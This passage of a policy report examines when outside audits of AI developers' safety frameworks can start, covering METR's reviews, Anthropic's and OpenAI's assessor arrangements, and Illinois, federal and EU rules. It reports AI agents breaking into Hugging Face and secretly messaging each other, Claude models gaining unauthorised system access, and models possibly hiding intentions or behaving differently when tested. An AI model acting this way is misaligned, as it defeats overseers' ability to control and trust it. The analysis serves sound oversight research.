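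Waiting can help a company if its auditors gain experience at other companies in the meantime. This was part of the SEC's plan for smaller companies, which were to be audited under a revised standard by auditors who had already spent several years examining larger ones. A pilot with a few AI developers would likewise give scarce auditors some practice before they audited the others, but the developers in the pilot would still get the weakest audits.

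An auditor can help readers by saying which problem limited each finding. If a control had no occasion to operate, the auditor should also set a date to test it again. If two competent auditors would reach different verdicts on the same evidence, the regulator needs to define the standard. Auditors find their own inexperience harder to recognise, so a second team should repeat a sample of their tests to see what they missed. In the second year of Sarbanes-Oxley, companies had more settled controls, auditors had more practice and the PCAOB had clarified its standard, so the fall from 15.7% to 10.3% can't show how much any one of these changes mattered.

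## When did the first outside reviews of AI companies' frameworks come, and what did they find?

METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk assessment in October 2025, about two years after Anthropic released the first AI safety framework. In that review and two more in 2026, METR found faults in Anthropic's evidence and reasoning but agreed that the risk was low or very low. None of the three reviews checked whether Anthropic had followed its framework. Anthropic and G42 have promised to allow outside checks of their compliance. But Anthropic's public log of policy changes listed no completed check by late May 2026, and G42 did not promise to publish its results.

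### Reviews of models, risk reports and frameworks

Outsiders were testing models before any framework existed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, starting with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and developers took part in 12 of them. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, but its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. Even a favourable evaluation like this would not show whether OpenAI had run its own tests on time or whether anyone had acted on the results.

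A risk report is a developer's periodic account of how dangerous its current models are and what it is doing about the danger. A reviewer of these reports starts from the company's argument and checks whether the evidence supports it, while design and compliance reviews of a framework start from the company's rules.

| What outsiders examine | Main question | When they can start | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
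| A model | What can it do, and do its safeguards hold? | When there is a version to test | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| A risk report | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | When there is a draft | METR on Anthropic's reports |
| A framework's design | Would following it keep risk acceptably low? | On publication day or earlier | SaferAI's scores for twelve companies |
| Compliance with a framework | Has the company done what it promised? | When the company has had something to comply with | Anthropic's promised yearly review |

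A company can truthfully say that outsiders have assessed its safety even if they tested only its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "third-party assessments" in roughly this sense, to mean evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to the evidence for the company's safety claims.

### What Anthropic found when it reviewed its own first year

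Of the published checks of framework compliance discussed here, the earliest was internal. Anthropic reported in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it had reviewed its first year under the policy and had fallen short in a few places. It described four of these shortfalls on its policy updates page. The last column below covers when an outside auditor could have noticed each one.

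| Shortfall | Anthropic's response | When an auditor could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months and clarified how to measure it | Only after the deadline |
| It replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update | Clarified the wording | The ambiguity on publication day, the replacement only later |
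| Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model | Began tracking these gaps | After the first tests, if the auditor knew how to test models |
| In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the "6x" buffer the policy required between current models and a dangerous capability | Changed the policy, because its techniques could not predict such a buffer confidently | On publication day, by asking how anyone would measure the buffer |

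A good design review in September 2023 might therefore have prevented two of the four problems. An auditor would have needed a record of the framework in use to catch the late evaluation, but a short record would have been enough, since the check only requires comparing dates.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and said it had used the three extra days to improve its evaluations. It had a better reason than one missed deadline for moving to six months. According to the policy's changelog, the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. With the longer interval, an auditor has about two scheduled evaluations a year to examine instead of four, so a record takes twice as long to build up.

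The weakness of this exercise is that Anthropic itself decided what counted as a shortfall, how serious it was and whether to change its conduct or its rules. Its two main lessons were that the policy needed more flexibility and that compliance needed better tracking. An outside auditor might have agreed that more flexibility was needed, but readers had only Anthropic's word for it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the new version, complained that the procedure for major decisions was little more than the chief executive and one officer deciding, and suggested strong third-party auditing as a more ambitious approach.

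### The terms of review in version 3.0

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* added outside review of risk reports. Under the policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all publicly available models and any internal models that pose significantly more risk. Staff draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it. It then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

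Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust. Anthropic can withhold from them only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so readers could have an outside opinion roughly 37 days after the board gets the report. By then, the two executives have already decided whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about releasing or developing models. Anthropic says it usually asks trusted outsiders for comments during drafting, and that it will try to move the full review ahead of the board's.

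Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that a safety researcher could not tell whether to agree with it. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this "a very high bar".

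Requiring a review makes sense when the public can't judge the report for itself. The first condition is harder to justify, because it would let a company wait until its most dangerous model to find out whether outside review works. Anthropic describes the arrangement as an experiment, with no established organisations or procedures to draw on. An experiment is safer to run on weaker models, and Anthropic has sought reviews well before its policy required them.

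Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed the terms. Version 3.2 allowed the trust to request a public or private review at any time and required its approval for the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 lets different reviewers take different sections, as long as someone covers each one, and requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public report. Each report also gets a coverage date, up to 30 days before publication, so reviewers can assess what was true on that day instead of keeping up with a company that changes every week. However, Anthropic now has to show the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees, whereas version 3.0 promised it to all staff with regular clearance, so fewer insiders may be able to spot a false statement.

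### METR's three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

| Published | Subject | Time taken | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 69 days from the start of the official review | Risk is low; three significant issues with the argument |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 days from the date on the version reviewed | Risk is very low but not negligible; several supporting claims are weak |
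| 8 May 2026 | Automation of research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | At least 69 days from the report's publication | Risk is very low, but the report does not adequately support that conclusion |

"Sabotage" here means that a model acts on its own and against its developer's intentions, and so contributes to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft of the report, a critique by one of its internal teams, sample data from its tests and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision about Opus 4's capabilities. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. To check for misrepresentation, METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

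In response to the checklist, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to stop writing down its bad intentions while still having them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An auditor who accepted the first answer would have missed this, no matter how many months of records the company had.

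An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, while the published version listed 12, three of them significant. Anthropic had addressed many of METR's criticisms, though some of the 12 issues were new. Reviewing a draft therefore improved Anthropic's report before the public relied on it. But the review took ten weeks, and Anthropic published a system card for a newer model, Haiku 4.5, before METR finished.

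In March, METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how much its alignment tests could detect. METR thought Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested and behave differently, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

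METR's May review was its first of a risk report under version 3.0, and it covered only one section of the report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development in any field, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because its sample was small, its framing was questionable and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". The argument also overlooked the chance that a model could greatly speed up AI research before it could automate all of it.

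METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

### What the May review says about timing

METR could find these faults without an operating record. Someone with the survey responses could have found the miscounted answer on the first day, and waiting a year would not have made the sample any larger. The extra weeks gave METR evidence about the model, so a late reviewer can be surer about the risk without learning more about how well the company assessed it.

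Readers can easily lose that distinction once a company starts correcting its report. METR wrote one review of the original and another of the expected revision, and advised readers to start with the first. If METR had published only the second, readers might have thought that Anthropic got the argument right without help.

Waiting also gave better evidence about the risk of automated research than about the risk of sabotage. If a model could automate a whole field of research, someone would probably have noticed within a few months, but a model that was good at hiding sabotage might look harmless for as long as a safe one would.

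A first risk report also can't include some of the material that would most interest an auditor. Version 3.0 requires each report to explain where Anthropic's safeguards have departed from those described in the previous report. A reviewer therefore has to wait three to six months, until the second report, to compare the safeguards Anthropic described with what it then did.

Review speed matters more as reports become regular. If Anthropic published every three months, a review that took 69 days would appear about three weeks before the next report replaced the one it covered. METR met the 30-day target in May only if it received the report on or after 8 April, more than a month after the report came out.

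METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion all three times. It takes no payment for this work, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic checked the October review for confidential information before publication, and METR says this changed none of its conclusions. The May review accuses Anthropic of miscounting, which suggests that METR was not trying to please the company. Still, nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if a reviewer rejected its conclusion while the company was preparing to release a model.

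### Has Anthropic reached the point where a full review is compulsory?

By November 2026, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the "highly capable" threshold. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and it published its findings a week later. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and thought AI accounted for most of the increase.

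Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the findings that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. If she is right, Anthropic must now obtain a full outside review whenever it significantly redacts a risk report. But the lower end of METR's range is far short of a doubling, and METR's baseline differs from the years 2018 to 2024 used in version 3.0. Anthropic had also revised the threshold in July, and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

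This makes the threshold a poor way to decide when a review is due. Anyone can check whether six months have passed or a company has released a model, but METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to check whether AI had doubled the pace of research there, and its estimate still covered a wide range.

The study also showed that little of the evidence may reach the public. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

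### Promised compliance reviews

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises that a third party will review about once a year whether it has kept the policy's "main procedural commitments", and version 3.4 leaves this promise unchanged. This review covers procedure, not whether the outcomes were good. It is separate from the review of Anthropic's risk report, which does not establish whether the company follows the rest of its policy. As of 26 May 2026, Anthropic's page of policy updates recorded the company's own findings from 2024 but did not mention a completed review.

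A review of a full year under version 3.0 can't take place before late February 2027, but a review of a shorter period could test a few commitments sooner. By late November 2026, Anthropic should have published a second risk report (due by late August) and given its board about three quarterly updates on possible violations. It should also have published a risk analysis within 30 days each time it determined that an internal model posed significantly more risk than those it had already analysed. The reviewer would need a list of those determinations to tell whether the absence of an analysis meant that Anthropic had missed the deadline or had found no such model.

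The promise has two gaps that Anthropic could close before the first review. The policy doesn't specify which commitments are the "main" ones, so the company could leave out an awkward one when it hires the reviewer. It also doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result, though it calls for reviewers of risk reports to publish their findings.

G42 made a similar promise when it launched its framework. In the announcement carried by Zawya, a business news site, the company said it would conduct internal audits, "engage in annual external reviews to ensure compliance" and publish a transparency report. The framework was public by October 2025, so the first annual review should have taken place by now, but this is unconfirmed. G42 committed to publishing only the transparency report, so it could have held or skipped the review without outsiders knowing.

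G42 may also have trouble finding a reviewer with no stake in the framework. METR and SaferAI both helped G42 write it, so either would be judging a company's use of its own advice. This would matter less in a compliance review than in a design review, because a compliance reviewer would not have to judge whether the advice was good.

### A review set off by an incident

An outside review can also start when something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, and METR published an outside investigation 37 days later, on 26 August. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

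These investigators had many records to review and very little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days at OpenAI's offices, two at first and the rest on later visits. To read everything in that time, each would have had to get through almost 4,000 messages and files a day. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details, was wrong or sounded too confident.

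A longer operating period would have made this problem worse. The company can help more by keeping its logs in a form that outside auditors can search and by agreeing in advance how long the auditors can stay. Auditors can ask for both when a framework first comes out, before any incident has happened.

The investigation examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation. An incident like this also triggers commitments in a framework, such as a duty to detect unauthorised actions or to restrict a model after a serious failure. A compliance review would start from the same logs but list each commitment that applied and check whether staff had carried it out. An incident may be the first real test of controls that might otherwise go unused for years.

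On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later said it planned to work with METR on an independent review. By then, METR was already studying the pace of Anthropic's research, and on 22 September it published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. METR, a small nonprofit, was therefore doing a large share of the industry's outside reviews, which limits how many companies can be reviewed at once.

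### OpenAI's outside assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, and said the agreements also supported its commitments under that autumn's White House accord. In the post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, "based on what each evaluation needs".

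| Assessor | Task | Limits and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI approves which staff they can interview |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
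| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish findings |

Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Her objection matters particularly for an operating audit, because a list of approved interviewees can be enough to learn how a test is designed, but the employees who know that a team skipped it may not be on the list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others,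 that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, and that it expects to deepen them over time.

Apollo's terms give it some protection against a company that wants to hide bad news. Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

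None of the four tasks, as OpenAI describes them, is to check whether the company follows its Preparedness Framework. Testing some of the claims still requires a record of operation, however. Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether demanding tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal an attempt. It can run the demanding tests as soon as it has a model. To find out whether models have tried during internal use, it needs complete logs of what they did, covering a period long enough to include the kinds of work that would have given them an opportunity.

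## When do AI laws, codes and proposals call for the first audit?

OpenAI's agreements with its assessors are voluntary, but Illinois will require outside audits from 1 January 2028, the same day it starts to require AI safety frameworks. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also start both duties together, while a 2025 draft of California's SB 53 put four years between them. None of the three requires a minimum amount of use before a framework's first audit.

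### Illinois: framework and auditor on the same day

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

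The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework, and must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of it. If a company becomes a large developer after that date, its audit duty begins 90 days after it qualifies.

The 90 days apply only to the audit. If a company with a frontier model first earns more than $500 million in 2028, it needs a framework on 1 January 2029 and must hire an auditor from 1 April. If it releases six models a year, it would have released one or two under the framework by then.

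The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have enough power to do the job. Much of that assessment is an implementation check, which an auditor could begin in January 2028, but judging compliance requires a record of the developer's conduct.

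### No operating period and no deadline for the report

SB 315 doesn't specify what period the audit must cover or when the auditor must finish. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, but SB 315 sets no other deadline for the report.

The word "annually" is also ambiguous. If it means once per calendar year, a developer could hire its first auditor in December 2028 and receive the report in mid-2029. If it means that an auditor must be in place from the first day, the auditor would start with a framework that Illinois had only just made compulsory. The auditor would then do best to follow the developer through 2028 and report at the end of the year.

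Both readings allow a first report based on a year of records, but neither requires it. A developer could hire an auditor in January, ask for a quick report and publish it in March, when the auditor might have seen only one release. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which might deter a careful auditor from giving an opinion on so little evidence. But no standard yet sets the minimum records needed to audit an AI safety framework.

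The EU's Digital Services Act avoided part of this problem by giving platforms a known date for publishing their first audits. Illinois could do the same by setting an operating period of, say, January to December 2028 and requiring the report by the following March.

The missing deadline could also affect how well Illinois reviews its own law. By 1 January 2029, the state's emergency management agency must produce its first annual report on safety incidents, with any changes it recommends to the law. If developers hire their auditors late in 2028, officials will have to write those recommendations before reading any audits.

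The law also doesn't explain how the auditor should treat old versions of a framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company revises its framework five times in a year, as Anthropic did in 2026, the auditor will have to work out which version applied to each release before judging whether the company followed it.

### Does the audit cover one section or the whole Act?

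Law firms describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as covering only the section on frameworks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describe an audit of compliance with the Act's requirements. The National Law Review has published one description of an audit of "safety-framework compliance" and another, in *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), of an audit of compliance with the Act.

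The law's wording supports DLA Piper's reading. The law requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10, and repeats "this Section" when it lists what the report must contain. The same passage uses "this Act" to define which unredacted documents the auditor can see, so the drafters seem to have chosen between the two terms deliberately.

Section 10 nevertheless covers more than the framework:

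| Inside section 10, so within the audit | Outside section 10 |
|---|---|
| Having a framework and complying with it | Reporting critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Reviewing the framework each year and publishing changes | Registering with the state and paying fees |
| Publishing a transparency report at each release | Protecting whistleblowers |
| Sending the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | |
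| Making no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | |

An auditor could therefore find that a developer had substantially complied without checking whether it reported an incident to the state on time. But a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents. If the developer promises in its framework to report them within 72 hours, a late report breaks the framework and falls within the audit.

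The scope also affects how much there is to audit on the first day. Section 10 gives the 2028 date only for the framework and audit duties. It gives no date for the provisions on transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements, which suggests that they apply as soon as the law takes effect in January 2027. If so, an auditor hired on 1 January 2028 would already have a year of transparency reports and about four internal-use summaries to examine. However, the National Law Review lists 2028 as the start date for transparency reports, so some developers may not prepare for the earlier date.

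The audit is a compliance review and doesn't assess the framework's quality. Section 10 lists ten matters that a framework must describe, including capability thresholds and the security of model weights. An auditor would check that the framework includes a threshold but wouldn't judge whether it is low enough.

### What record will exist by 2028?

Most large developers will already have a framework in place before the Illinois duty begins. California has required them to publish and follow one since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027. By the time the Illinois duty begins, a developer with six releases a year could have made twelve under a legally binding framework. If all twelve were clean, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate of its release checks would be 22%. If the auditor looked only at the six releases of 2028 and found them all clean, the limit would be 39%.

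Auditors might have to argue for access to the older records. The law gives them access to everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, and a developer could object that its conduct in 2026 is irrelevant to a duty that began in 2028. An auditor could reply that nobody can assess internal controls in detail without seeing how they have worked. A missed evaluation in 2027 would not breach the Illinois framework duty, but it would be good evidence about the control that failed. The developer and auditor would do well to agree in the contract on access to these records.

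The older records are useful only where the controls have stayed the same. OpenAI has made that more likely by designing one framework to match all three state laws. A developer that writes a separate document for Illinois, or rewrites its procedures late in 2027, would leave the auditor with far fewer useful records.

Developers may have trouble finding a qualified auditor. Latham & Watkins expects the pool to be small, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that the law requires. The firm advises developers to start looking now. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the compulsory one. In late 2027, a trial auditor could test almost two years of Californian records, and the developer could then fix any problems before Illinois required it to publish anything.

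### The audits that California and New York dropped

California considered compulsory audits before Illinois did, in SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol, much the same thing as a framework, before training one of the largest models. It would have taken effect on 1 January 2025 and required developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2026, so the first audit could have covered up to a year of records.

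Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he criticized it for singling out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings, and warned that it could give the public a false sense of security. He objected to the bill's whole approach, so the veto is not evidence that a year was too short or too long.

Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, followed it with SB 53. The July 2025 version would have required safety frameworks from January 2026 and yearly audits from January 2030. At six releases a year, the first auditors would have had 24 releases to examine. If they had found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would have fallen to about 12%. Legislators removed the audit requirement in September 2025, shortly before they passed the bill.

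As introduced in 2025, New York's RAISE Act would have required a large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting the day the law took effect or 90 days after the developer first qualified as one. The version the legislature passed that June had no audit requirement. Illinois later adopted the original timing rule almost word for word.

The amended bills don't explain these deletions. Legislators may have worried about cost or a shortage of auditors, or they may have given up the audit to win votes. The dates are only weak evidence of the reason. Collecting the first useful records doesn't take four years, so the 2030 date in SB 53 looks more like time for an auditing profession to develop. But the two states deleted audits with opposite timetables, which suggests that changing the date alone would not have prevented the deletions.

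The politics of audits have since shifted somewhat. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 even though the bill included the audit, according to Mondaq. In 2026, matching bills in the New York State Senate and Assembly proposed outside checks on whether large developers follow their own frameworks. Virginia has enacted a law that requires officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations would be feasible, according to DLA Piper.

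### Europe: the company assesses itself within a year

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. One way for them to show that they comply is to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories to its safety chapter must have a framework and must carry out a "framework assessment" in two parts:

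- For adequacy, the company assesses whether the framework suits the risks of its models.
- For adherence, it identifies any cases since the last assessment in which it failed to follow the framework, explains why they happened, and decides what to correct.

The company must assess its framework at least every 12 months, starting from when it places the model on the market. For a signatory that released its first covered model in September 2025, the first assessment was therefore due by September 2026. The company must do the assessment sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will materially undermine, the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. A serious incident or a major change in how the company develops its models could provide such grounds.

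Counting the time to the first audit from the model's release works better than counting from the framework's publication, because a company that has released a model will have used at least some of its release controls. The early trigger also stops a company from waiting eleven months to reconsider a framework that has just failed.

However, the Code lets companies do the framework assessment themselves. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that European rules recommend outside evaluators for large developers but don't require them. A later auditor can still use a company's own assessment. If the company recorded lapses and their causes, the auditor can check whether it fixed them and whether it missed any others.

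### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large developers would have to hire independent verification organisations, which a federal AI centre would license and oversee. These organisations would audit each developer twice a year, and whenever the centre's director asked. They would check compliance with the law and also judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, an adequacy review that Illinois doesn't require.

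*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft was later split into 11 bills because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight House committees. The rules on catastrophic risk went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would give a large developer one year from enactment to publish a framework, or 90 days from when it first qualifies, whichever is later. The same deadline applies to hiring a compliance auditor, and audits would be annual after that. A developer could therefore wait until the last permitted day to both publish its framework and hire an auditor. As in Illinois, the law would require publication within 30 days of receiving the audit report but set no deadline for the report itself.

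The federal deadlines are stricter than they first appear, for two reasons. The audit tests only compliance with the framework itself, so an auditor would have no other duties to examine while waiting for a compliance record to build up. Each day of a continuing violation also counts separately, with a penalty of up to $1 million, so a developer that hired its auditor ten days late could owe up to $10 million. By contrast, Illinois caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

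The bill would add a second, more demanding review for the biggest companies. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a "very large" developer as one that, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Such a developer would have to retain a licensed verification organisation for "ongoing assessment" of whether its framework and safeguards work well enough. The organisation could demand unredacted records at any time. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model.

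A verification organisation could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could defend itself by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix, which the developer failed to make. This would give the organisation a reason to report weaknesses early, when it has little evidence that a control works but can already see what is missing.

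Federal officials would have 180 days from enactment to write minimum requirements for frameworks, which would leave developers about six months to meet them. The first Sarbanes-Oxley auditors struggled with a standard that was only about six months old. That much time may therefore be enough for developers to write a framework, but not for auditors to agree on how to judge it.

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the various pieces could be ready for a floor vote in December. If Congress had enacted the bill in December, the first federal auditors would have had to be in place by December 2027, a few weeks before those in Illinois.

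The bill might also replace state laws, because it would bar states from imposing duties on developers in areas such as auditing. This clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Even without it, Illinois will let developers follow a designated federal law instead of its own if the federal law requires audits that are at least about as strict.

### The White House accord: an auditor but no date

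On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others.

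*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes terms under which an outside assessor checks whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Operating audits use this kind of wording, so it implies that the assessor will have a record of use to examine. But the published terms don't set a date for the first assessment, an operating period or an interval between assessments, so a company could keep its promise by starting in 2026 or in 2029.

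The accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Because a company can choose an "auditor or evaluator", it might hire a firm to test its models without ever having anyone check whether staff followed its procedures.

The accord also leaves open the possibility of making these steps law. Trump has since created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement on 4 October. For now, the accord is unlikely to satisfy Illinois's exception for federal rules, which applies only if those rules require an audit.

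### GovAI's three ways to schedule a review

Homewood and colleagues, in their guide for GovAI, compare three ways to decide when a compliance review takes place.

| Schedule | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc: the company chooses each time | Suits a company that is new to reviews and short of staff | The company can leave long gaps, or wait until its compliance looks good |
| Time-based: at fixed intervals | Outsiders know when to expect the next review | Staff may behave better only around the review |
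| Event-based: after a trigger such as a planned release or a major incident | Puts scrutiny where the risk is highest | Can delay a release, and leaves long gaps if nothing happens |

The paper suggests ad hoc reviews for a company that wants a minimal approach, and a review every 12 months for its two fuller approaches. It also considers more frequent reviews under the most comprehensive approach, but concludes that the extra benefit probably wouldn't justify the cost. Anthropic has promised a compliance review about once a year, which matches the 12-month suggestion.

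GovAI gives advice on the interval between reviews but doesn't set a date for the first. Its advice does imply that if the reviewer will test specific controls, the company must first translate its framework into controls and put them into practice. A company that publishes a framework in January and finishes this work in June would have only half a year of records by the following January.

Auditing more often also doesn't give auditors more releases to examine in a year, but it can reveal failures sooner. Under the twice-yearly audits in the Great American AI Act draft, a developer with six releases a year would have about three examined in each audit. By December, the auditors would have seen the same six releases as an annual auditor. But they would have caught a failure that occurred in February several months sooner, and the company could have fixed it before the next launch.

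Staff may take more care when they expect a reviewer. Homewood and colleagues observe that this is a weakness of scheduled reviews but a strength of event-based ones, because the extra care can come just before a release. In practice, companies leave outside evaluators very little time before a release. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release, but gave it four. A voluntary standard for such evaluations says that evaluators often need at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

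A compliance reviewer would have even less time, because the company may not finish its own evaluation report until shortly before launch. One solution is to let the release trigger a review that finishes after launch. The reviewer could check before launch that the report exists and that the right person has signed it, then spend the month after launch checking whether the evaluators did the work properly.

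Companies can combine a yearly review, which would catch routine lapses, with extra reviews after serious incidents. The EU Code already uses this combination for companies' own assessments.

### Continuous auditing and the four assurance levels

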